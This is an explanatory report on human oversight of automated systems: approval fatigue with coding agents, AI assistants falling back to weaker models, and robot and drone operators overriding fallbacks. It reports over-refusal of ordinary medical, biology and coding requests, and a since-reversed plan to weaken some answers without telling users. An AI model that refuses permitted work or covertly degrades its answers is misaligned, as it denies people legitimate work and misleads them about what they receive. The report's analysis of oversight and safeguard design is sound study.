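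The larger difficulty is that approvals are hard to interpret. In the test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90 per cent or more as a preference for fewer check-ins, and Claude Code's users average above that. An agent that learns from tired people could mistake their fatigue for trust and ask them even less often. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Refusals and corrections may be a better guide because they take effort.

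### Has attention moved, or have people stopped checking?

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved their attention to where it matters. They reject many plans. In Anthropic's follow-up study, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Someone who monitors the agent this way and can undo mistakes may lose little by not approving each command. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible.

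The less reassuring reading is that people have given up some oversight without replacing it. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards. Only 20 per cent of all respondents kept or audited a log of the agent's actions. Someone who only watches the agent may also step in too late, because a command can delete files before anyone can interrupt it.

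The rise in interruptions does not show which of the two readings is right, because most interruptions have little to do with safety. According to Anthropic, people most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing context (32 per cent), or because it was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent gave a misunderstood task as a reason for stepping in, and 34 per cent gave a risky or destructive command. The evidence best fits a mixture of both readings, in which experienced users monitor whether the agent is doing the job but pay less attention to whether each action is safe.

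Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The EU's Article 14 similarly calls for people to be able to intervene. The tester study supports the argument against requiring approval, since routine approval caught so little. But it doesn't show that monitoring works better, because it compared approval with a classifier and not with a person watching the agent work.

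Anthropic could distinguish between the two readings by linking each user's approvals and interruptions over time and grading the actions by how dangerous they were. If people who approve automatically have shifted their attention to the actions that matter, they should interrupt dangerous actions much more often than harmless ones, and before the damage is done. If they have stopped checking, they should interrupt both about equally often.

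Researchers could use August's change of default to reduce selection bias, because it moved people into auto mode who had not sought it out. They could compare these users' interruptions before and after the change with those of Enterprise users, who switched later or not at all. They would need to look especially at dangerous actions that the classifier allowed, since only a person could still have stopped those.

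Researchers could repeat the tester study in people's own projects, with their consent, using commands that look dangerous but do nothing. Some participants would have to approve each action, while others would watch and could interrupt. Asking them immediately afterwards what they had seen would distinguish those who missed the command from those who understood it and let it run.

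## How do users respond when an AI assistant falls back to a weaker model?

An AI assistant can have a weaker model answer any request that looks risky, rather than wait for permission as a coding agent might. The best-documented case of this fallback is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Users complained about how often it fell back, but they objected most strongly to a restriction they would not have been able to see.

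### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted organisations, with fewer restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the model was good enough at hacking and biology to help people cause serious harm, so it added classifiers, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, to check every request. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

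When an Anthropic app falls back to a weaker model, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers that trigger fallbacks also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user did not write can cause a fallback. When that happens, the user may be unable to work out why the model changed, even with the notice.

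Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to send it to the weaker model. This hands control back to the user, but it does not give them an answer from Fable 5.

Companies that build their own products on Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. Whether their customers learn about a switch depends on the product's design. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that after one fallback, later requests in the conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8 with no marker in the answer, although the usage record still shows which model responded.

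### The restriction that users would not have seen

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, originally described a different safeguard for some requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by changing the prompt or adjusting the model. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, but Willison (2026) preserved it.

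Anthropic restricted such requests because it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards (*System Card*, 2026).

The objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Some prominent users were more positive, including Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic. He praised the model but thought the safeguards were a little too sensitive.

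In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objected to a model that became less capable without notifying him, which he described as "categorically misaligned AI". He said he could no longer trust it for his work building models.

That loss of trust can affect far more answers than the restriction does. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training a model cannot tell whether Fable 5 made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer on purpose. When the fallback is visible, the researcher at least knows which answers to check or which questions to ask elsewhere.

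Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers, announced that these requests would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

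Anthropic also explained in the statement that it had hidden the safeguard because people can test a visible one to find its limits, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, and Anthropic had expected this one to affect very few harmless requests. The company warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false triggers while it improved the classifiers.

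Reactions to the change were mixed. One person replying to ClaudeDevs welcomed being able to tell which model had answered each test prompt. Another complained about having to stop the weaker model, switch back to Fable 5 and try again. Lambert praised the quick change but said it had not fully restored trust, and Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

The critics Goldman quotes objected to a policy they had read about and did not report receiving weakened answers themselves. Anyone who did receive one would not have been notified. The dispute is therefore evidence of how people respond when they learn that a hidden fallback exists, but little evidence of what they do while unaware of one. Presumably they carry on, perhaps rewriting a good question because the answer was bad.

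### What the company's estimates count

Anthropic estimated that the visible safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, counting any session with at least one fallback. It expected the hidden restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The two percentages cannot be compared directly because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of all traffic. The session figure would also exclude the hidden restriction, which did not cause a fallback.

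A small average can also hide a large effect on a few users. If all the restricted traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic in total, the restriction would have affected 30 per cent of their traffic. If each sent ten times the average, it would have affected 3 per cent.

The same applies to the visible safeguards. Even if fewer than 5 per cent of sessions trigger a fallback, most biologists could see one every day while most programmers never see one.

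### False triggers in ordinary work

Soon after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, although the same question later worked normally. The same switch happened to Osmani, a software developer, with a statistics calculator for clinical trials. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards, according to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, however, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong reported hardly encountering the classifiers.

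*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested the model more systematically than these individual reports and found that it refused medical exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, as well as typical cases of inherited metabolic disease. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the biology classifier was responsible.

They considered this content well outside the classifier's documented scope and pointed out that refusals were far more common than Anthropic's estimate of 5 per cent. However, Anthropic had said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back for the time being. A set of medical questions should also produce more refusals than an average session, which may have nothing to do with medicine. The study is good evidence that the safeguards affected legitimate medical work, but it does not show that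 Anthropic's overall estimate was wrong.

### Which model did the benchmarks measure?

Independent testers also had to decide how to treat answers that came from Opus 4.8 after a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis found that about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index triggered the fallback, and included those answers in Fable 5's score.

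Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. When it counted the fallback answers from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 got 93.18 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and came second. Its score fell to 55.56 per cent and its rank to 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Its overall score on the company's main index barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, so the effect of counting refusals as failures depended heavily on the subject.

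Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of them and that Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. The software recorded the change in a separate log and left the answer unmarked, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A fallback that is visible to someone using an app can therefore still be easy to miss in automated testing.

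The score with fallback is probably more useful to someone choosing an assistant, because it describes the service they will get. A researcher studying Fable 5's own abilities needs to separate the two models' results, and even then the questions Fable 5 answered may not be a fair sample.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) shows how much a fallback model can help by comparing different configurations on identical prompts. Opus 4.8 alone had an accuracy of 74 per cent, while Fable 5 with the fallback reached 92 per cent. The researchers put the loss from Fable 5's safety layer at 16 per cent when there was no fallback. Even with the fallback, 43 of the 1,080 test runs returned no answer, and in 38 of those Opus 4.8 had also refused.

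### Why Anthropic accepted false triggers

On 12 June, three days after the launch, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. it-daily reported that programmers using C, C++ and Rust seemed particularly affected. In some cases, even a request to find unused lines of code triggered a switch to Opus.

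Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, an approach it calls a *safety margin*. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Harm to other people can justify many false alarms, as in the earlier drone calculation, but Anthropic has to make its own estimates of how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do.

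Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains why the company initially blocked almost all biology requests. Useful and dangerous research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic released it earlier so that people in other fields could use it, even though this would frustrate legitimate biology users.

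By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Everyday questions about health and school biology should now trigger far fewer. Requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

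The 85 per cent figure covers all biology fallbacks, including justified ones. A company could achieve a similar reduction by making its classifier less sensitive, so the figure alone does not show that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate.

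### ChatGPT's change of model in mid-conversation

OpenAI had faced similar complaints nine months before the Fable 5 launch. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed the company's safety rules more consistently. OpenAI therefore considered the replacement better suited to these conversations, although many users thought it was worse.

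By late September, users of GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, were complaining about its replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models for individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

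Users have to suspect a model change before they can ask about it, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that the model could change without their noticing. The Decoder noted that Turley's description covered more conversations than the cases of acute distress OpenAI had first mentioned. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose their own model. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users welcomed the safety features.

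| Fallback | What the user gets | How the user can find out | Whom it is meant to protect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology | An answer from an Opus model | A notice and a label | Possible victims of misuse |
| Fable 5, AI development, as first announced | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | No notice | The public, from riskier AI systems |
| Fable 5, AI development, after the reversal | An answer from an Opus model | A notice and a label | The public, from riskier AI systems |
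| ChatGPT, sensitive conversations | An answer from another OpenAI model | By asking which model is active | Mainly the user |

The ChatGPT users had a stronger claim to the final decision because the fallback was mainly for their own benefit. An adult who wants to discuss a bereavement with a particular model may reasonably object to OpenAI choosing another. The argument is weaker for someone in acute distress, whose judgement may be impaired, like the disoriented fighter pilot's.

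OpenAI faced the visibility problem again in 2026, when it rerouted requests from some accounts using its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes notices that were still being rolled out to some versions of the product. Affected users could regain access through a verification programme. For some later models, OpenAI instead shows a message that extra safety checks may take time, and lets the user wait or switch to a faster but possibly less capable model.

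### Accept, complain, appeal or leave

The Dutch drone pilot could cancel the drone's return to base with one button. A Fable 5 user can select the stronger model again, but the classifiers still apply. A pilot may need to override the drone because he knows about an obstacle it cannot detect. But a safeguard against misuse would be worthless if the person making a dangerous request could cancel it, so an honest researcher cannot override a false trigger either.

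Public complaints do not show how most people responded to the fallback. Someone who got a good answer from Opus 4.8 had little reason to post about it, and someone who changed to another company's assistant may not have posted either. Anthropic's estimates cover how often the safeguards triggered, not what users did afterwards. The company's records could show how many people continued with the weaker model, switched back or ended the conversation.

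Users lose little by accepting the weaker model's answer when the question is easy. Opus 4.8 can presumably explain what protein is about as well as Fable 5 can. A researcher who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 could not do the work loses more, as does a user who does not realise that the rest of the conversation will stay on the weaker model.

**Complaining** in public helped change the hidden restriction within two days. Complaints about false triggers took longer to have a visible effect. Users can also report individual mistakes through feedback buttons, and Anthropic says these reports help it adjust the classifiers. Reporting may help with future requests, but the user still has to finish the current task with the weaker model or without a model.

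**Appealing** can mean reporting a mistaken block, which developers can do through a form, or applying for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes verification programmes that take such applications for defensive cybersecurity and life-sciences research. The life-sciences programme is for organisations, so it offers little to a student whose revision questions set off the biology classifier.

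**Leaving** is the hardest response to measure from outside. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His customers may be unusual, since people who pay for a routing service already want to use more than one model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it promised some users roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, which suggests it took the risk of losing customers seriously.

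## Which designs change how operators respond?

Nearly every operator who had a changed display in the Toulouse robot experiment let the robot go home. In 2011, Dehais and colleagues compared 12 people who had the ordinary display with 11 whose camera picture was interrupted when the battery fault began. For the second group, the video vanished for one second, a message explaining the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds, and then the video returned with the message on top for three more. The robot stood still throughout.

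Dehais and colleagues call this kind of interruption a *cognitive countermeasure*. It is meant to free an absorbed operator's attention by removing the picture they are focused on. An extra alarm often fails to free their attention.

| After the battery fault | Ordinary display (12 people) | Changed display (11 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said they noticed the fault | 4 | 11 |
| Let the robot return | 4 | 10 |
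| Heart rate above resting level | 11.48 beats per minute | 1.55 beats per minute |
| Share of gaze time on the video | 91.13% | 60.05% |
| Areas of the display looked at | 4.66 | 7.81 |

If the display made no difference, a result favouring the second group this strongly would occur by chance only about once in 140 times. Before the fault, the groups had similar heart rates and spent similar amounts of time looking at the video. Some of the later difference in these measures would arise whatever the display's effect, because people who have stopped driving can relax and look around, and because the video was missing for four seconds. The operators' decisions are therefore better evidence than their heart rates or gaze.

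The eleventh operator with the changed display understood that the battery was failing but thought it had enough charge left, and steered towards the target until the experiment ended 50 seconds later. A more noticeable alert would not have changed this, because the operator was persisting deliberately.

Knowingly carrying on may have been more common than one in eleven. Mercier and colleagues report what seems to be the same trial with twelve people, two of whom knowingly carried on, one for 26 seconds and one for 50. Tessier and Dehais count two out of eleven. If the twelfth participant, whom the 2011 paper left out, was the person who carried on for 26 seconds, that paper agrees with Mercier and colleagues, but Tessier and Dehais's count still doesn't fit. One in eleven and two in twelve are both compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 41 per cent.

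### Did the picture have to disappear?

The experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the video, because the changed display also put an explanation where the operator was looking, and the robot stopped moving. Any of these changes could have helped. The explanation supplied what most people in the other group were missing, and the pause gave operators several seconds without a moving robot to correct.

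The best evidence that removing the video affected operators comes from the first second, before the explanation appeared. In that second, nine of the eleven operators looked away from the empty video area. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the panel showing the stage of the mission and one at the map. The battery icon had just changed colour, which may have attracted some of them, but the nine operators who persisted in the 2012 report never looked at it. To separate the causes, researchers could stop the robot for every operator and vary only whether the video disappears and whether an explanation appears.

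Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020), in *Red Alert*, tested whether a full-screen flash helps air traffic controllers notice alerts. Twenty-two experienced controllers guided simulated aircraft through two busy 15-minute scenarios, each with six alerts warning that aircraft were too close together. In one scenario, the whole screen also flashed a faint orange-red for 0.3 seconds at each alert, while everything on it stayed readable. With the flash, controllers detected 69.4 per cent of the alerts, compared with 57.9 per cent without it, and their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds. Their performance in guiding the aircraft did not change significantly.

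Nobody had told the controllers what the flash meant. Half of them worked it out and detected 91.7 per cent of the alerts when the flash was present. The other half saw the flash but took it for a fault in the software or screen, or for a deliberate attempt to distract them. They detected only 47 per cent, and the flash made no difference to their performance. The controllers who understood the flash may have been better at spotting alerts anyway, but its benefit was significantly larger for them. People can therefore notice an interruption without knowing how to respond to it. In the robot experiment, the message supplied that information.

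Interruptions can also do harm. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared several alert designs and found that two intrusive ones impaired controllers' performance on their main task, while a simpler animated box caught their attention without doing so. Dehais and colleagues want designers to use their countermeasure only when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk, for example before a collision. Because even a brief loss of information could be dangerous, they say the system must first analyse the situation reliably. A false activation could cause an accident if, for example, the driver was steering around a pedestrian.

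### A controller that looks for a plan both sides can accept

Mercier and colleagues designed an authority controller that would detect a conflict like the one in Toulouse and try to resolve it.

The controller represents a plan as a graph of everything the plan depends on. Mercier and colleagues call each item a *resource*, which can be physical, such as the steering or the battery's energy, or abstract, such as a task, a goal or a safety distance. Arrows show which resources need which others. Driving to a waypoint, for example, needs energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. A conflict exists if a resource disappears while a plan is using it, or if two users try to control something that only one can use at a time.

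The controller then works through these steps:

1. It asks the robot's planning software for a new plan that keeps all the existing goals and leaves everyone's authority unchanged. The plan may include giving the operator information.
2. If there is no such plan, it allows changes to who may take which resource, and the software searches again.
3. If that also fails, the software drops one or more goals.

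Suppose the battery fault occurs while the operator is steering towards the target. The robot no longer has the energy for its original plan, so it makes a new plan to drive home and takes over the steering. The operator then moves the joystick, and both are trying to steer. If the battery will last six minutes, the drive home takes four and reading the target takes one, the robot can let the operator finish before it leaves. If the drive home takes five and a half minutes, no plan can include both the reading and the return, whoever steers. The controller would have to give up the target, and might have to prevent the operator from taking over the steering.

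This could help with both kinds of persistence. Information could alert an operator who has missed the fault, and a plan that allows time to finish could satisfy one who understands the fault and disagrees. But like the control switcher that Chiou and colleagues tested on a search robot, the controller can detect that the operator has taken the steering but not where the operator wants to go. In the example, the robot would have to ask how much longer the operator needed.

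Mercier and colleagues tested only the step of informing the operator, using the display that replaced the video. In their design, this display appears when gaze data show that the operator has missed the alerts. According to the 2011 paper, however, it appeared in the trial at the same moment as the fault, so the operators had no chance to notice the ordinary alerts first, as about a third of them probably would have. The trial is good evidence that the message works, but it provides little evidence about whether the controller can detect when an operator needs it. Mercier and colleagues also did not settle what should justify taking authority away from a person.

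### Explanations that include the reason

Here, an interface is *transparent* if its users can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experimental studies of transparency in safety-critical work, published up to January 2021. The results were mixed but mostly positive, and were clearest when people had to accept or reject a proposal from the automation. More information generally helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and it did not increase their workload. Some people decided faster with it and others more slowly. When people only monitored the automation, the benefits were unclear.

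The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson that are especially relevant because the participants were licensed nuclear plant operators. The operators' awareness of the situation improved when spoken feedback covered what the automation was doing, what equipment had failed and why, but not when feedback covered only what the automation was doing. The Toulouse results fit this pattern, since only participants who looked at the battery display, which showed the reason for the return, understood it.

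In the third nuclear experiment, operators had separate displays showing what the automation running the whole plant was doing. They became worse at detecting problems in the plant's processes. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have been able to monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant. A drone's explanation is therefore probably best placed in or beside the camera picture, not on another page of the app.

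Explanations mainly address unaware persistence, but they can also change a deliberate decision that rests on a mistaken belief. The eleventh operator in the robot experiment thought the battery would last, and he couldn't tell from the words "Low battery" whether he was right. A display of the minutes of battery remaining and the minutes needed to get home would have let him check. It might also have shown that he was right and that persisting was justified.

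This evidence has limits. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people who were not experts in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The benefits may also be smaller for a fallback, because accepting a proposal is easier than giving up a task midway.

### Sounds, vibrations and early warnings

A sound can reach operators wherever they are looking, and drivers can feel a vibration while they look at a phone. Both are meant for operators who persist because they haven't noticed what the system did. They may still fail. Dehais and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which absorbed pilots neglected auditory alarms as well as visual ones. Several alarms at once can also confuse people, so Dehais and colleagues suggest silencing the less important ones until the operator has dealt with the urgent problem. Sound helps much less when operators disagree with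 the machine, as in Chiou and colleagues' study, where operators took back control of the robot despite the alarms.

An early warning gives operators time to notice a fallback before it begins and, if they want, to finish what they are doing. It helps with operators who deliberately persist only if they stop when that time is up, which the Dutch drone pilot did not do. A very early warning may also look like a false alarm, as very early take-over requests can.

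### Making an override a separate decision

A *veto period* is a short delay in which the operator can stop a fallback before it takes effect, such as the ten seconds before a DJI drone's low-battery return. A pilot who disagrees can cancel the return, and if the pilot has not noticed the message, the drone flies home, which is usually safer. This delay is suitable when a battery has minutes left, but not when a fighter jet is about to hit the ground and the system must act immediately.

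A veto period works only if the operator cannot veto by accident. In Toulouse, people who had not noticed the return cancelled it by continuing to steer. If cancelling had required a separate button, the robot could have driven home while they kept steering, and operators who understood the fault could still have cancelled the return. Deliberate and accidental persistence would also have been distinguishable in the robot's logs. However, a separate button would give less protection when the fallback itself is wrong, as it was in Brixton.

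Asking operators to confirm an override should prevent accidental ones. For example, a message that sport mode would end the return might have stopped the police pilot in Poole.

Confirmation is less likely to stop a deliberate override. The Dutch pilot, for example, would probably have pressed cancel twice. People can also confirm out of habit, as they may with a coding agent's permission requests. A more useful prompt would give the pilot new information by stating the consequence, such as that in two minutes the drone will no longer be able to reach home. These arguments rest on accidents and on evidence from other systems, because none of the robot experiments varied whether an override needed confirmation.

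In a handback, the person receiving control has to confirm the transfer. Airline pilots already do this when one takes over the controls from the other. An autopilot could likewise warn the crew before it disconnects and keep flying until a pilot responds. This would address the danger that nobody is in control, provided the autopilot can still fly safely while it waits.

### Practice with fallbacks that come as a surprise

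The Toulouse operators had practised the low-battery procedure only once, when they knew what was coming. Practice like this teaches people how to respond once they recognise a fault, but does little to train them to recognise one while busy.

*FOCUS*, a paper about an assistant that helps pilots manage startle, calls recurrent training and experience the first barriers against it. Saint-Lot and colleagues also concluded that controllers would need training with the flash, since half of them had misunderstood it. Neither result shows that practice with surprise faults makes operators comply with a fallback. A direct test would give one group several unannounced battery faults during training and another group the same number of announced ones, then compare the groups on a new mission. If the first-failure effect explains much of the Toulouse result, the group trained with unannounced faults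 should do considerably better.

This kind of practice is meant to reduce unaware persistence. It could also affect deliberate persistence, but not always for the better. A pilot who cancels a return in training and then has only seconds to find a landing site learns how little extra time an override gives, but one who cancels five simulated returns and gets home every time learns to see the warnings as too cautious. Trainers would need to make the consequences as close to those of real flights as they can.

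### Adapting to the operator's state

A robot could reserve its stronger interventions for the operators who need them if it could identify them. Tessier and Dehais describe a detector that combines signs of attentional tunnelling: the share of time the operator spends looking at the video, the number of screen areas they look at, how often their gaze moves between areas, and their heart rate and its variation. They show its output for two operators, one who never understood the conflict and one who did.

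They considered both outputs consistent with the operators' behavior. But both times the detector's reading rose to its highest level while the operator was steering, before the battery fault, and was still there when the conflict began. The second operator's reading fell only after the conflict had ended, taking about ten seconds to reach the lowest level. The detector therefore gave the same reading for both operators when a robot would have to decide whether to interrupt.

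It would also be poor at identifying deliberate persistence. In Mercier and colleagues' report, the two people who were given the changed display and knowingly carried on had looked at all three alerts, as had the ten who let the robot go.

In *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction*, Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020) tried to predict performance. Eighteen engineering students each completed four missions of up to ten minutes, working with a simulated robot to put out forest fires. The students also had to keep a water tank filled and repair its leaks. Every ten seconds, the software randomly chose whether the robot or the student would drive. The researchers recorded the students' key presses, gaze and heartbeats, and divided the 72 missions at the median score.

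Students put out more fires when driving than the robot did by itself in the high-scoring missions, but fewer in the low-scoring ones. Chanel and colleagues suggest that a future system should give control to people who are doing well and switch to autonomy for those who are struggling. That is plausible, but dividing the missions by score exaggerates the contrast. Fires put out under manual control count towards the total score, so missions with good manual driving tend to fall in the high-scoring half even if the robot's help is equally useful to everyone.

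The study's best classifiers used all the measurements from a ten-second period to predict whether it came from a high-scoring or a low-scoring mission. Their balanced accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Without the eye-tracking data, the best result was 68 per cent. At 74 per cent, a system that made a new decision every ten seconds would misjudge about 16 of the 60 periods in a full mission. It could make fewer mistakes by combining several periods, but would then react more slowly. Accuracy may also be lower for a new operator if the classifiers were trained on other periods from the same missions they were tested on. The study did not test a robot that adapted to these predictions, so it does not show that adapting would improve performance.

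The study does show one way that adapting to the operator could go wrong. In low-scoring missions, students pressed the driving keys more often while the robot was driving itself, when the keys were no use, and less often when they were supposed to be driving. They had apparently lost track of who was in control. A system that switched to autonomy whenever someone struggled would therefore impose extra changes of control on the people most likely to miss them. Chanel and colleagues recognise this risk and say that operators must detect and understand each change.
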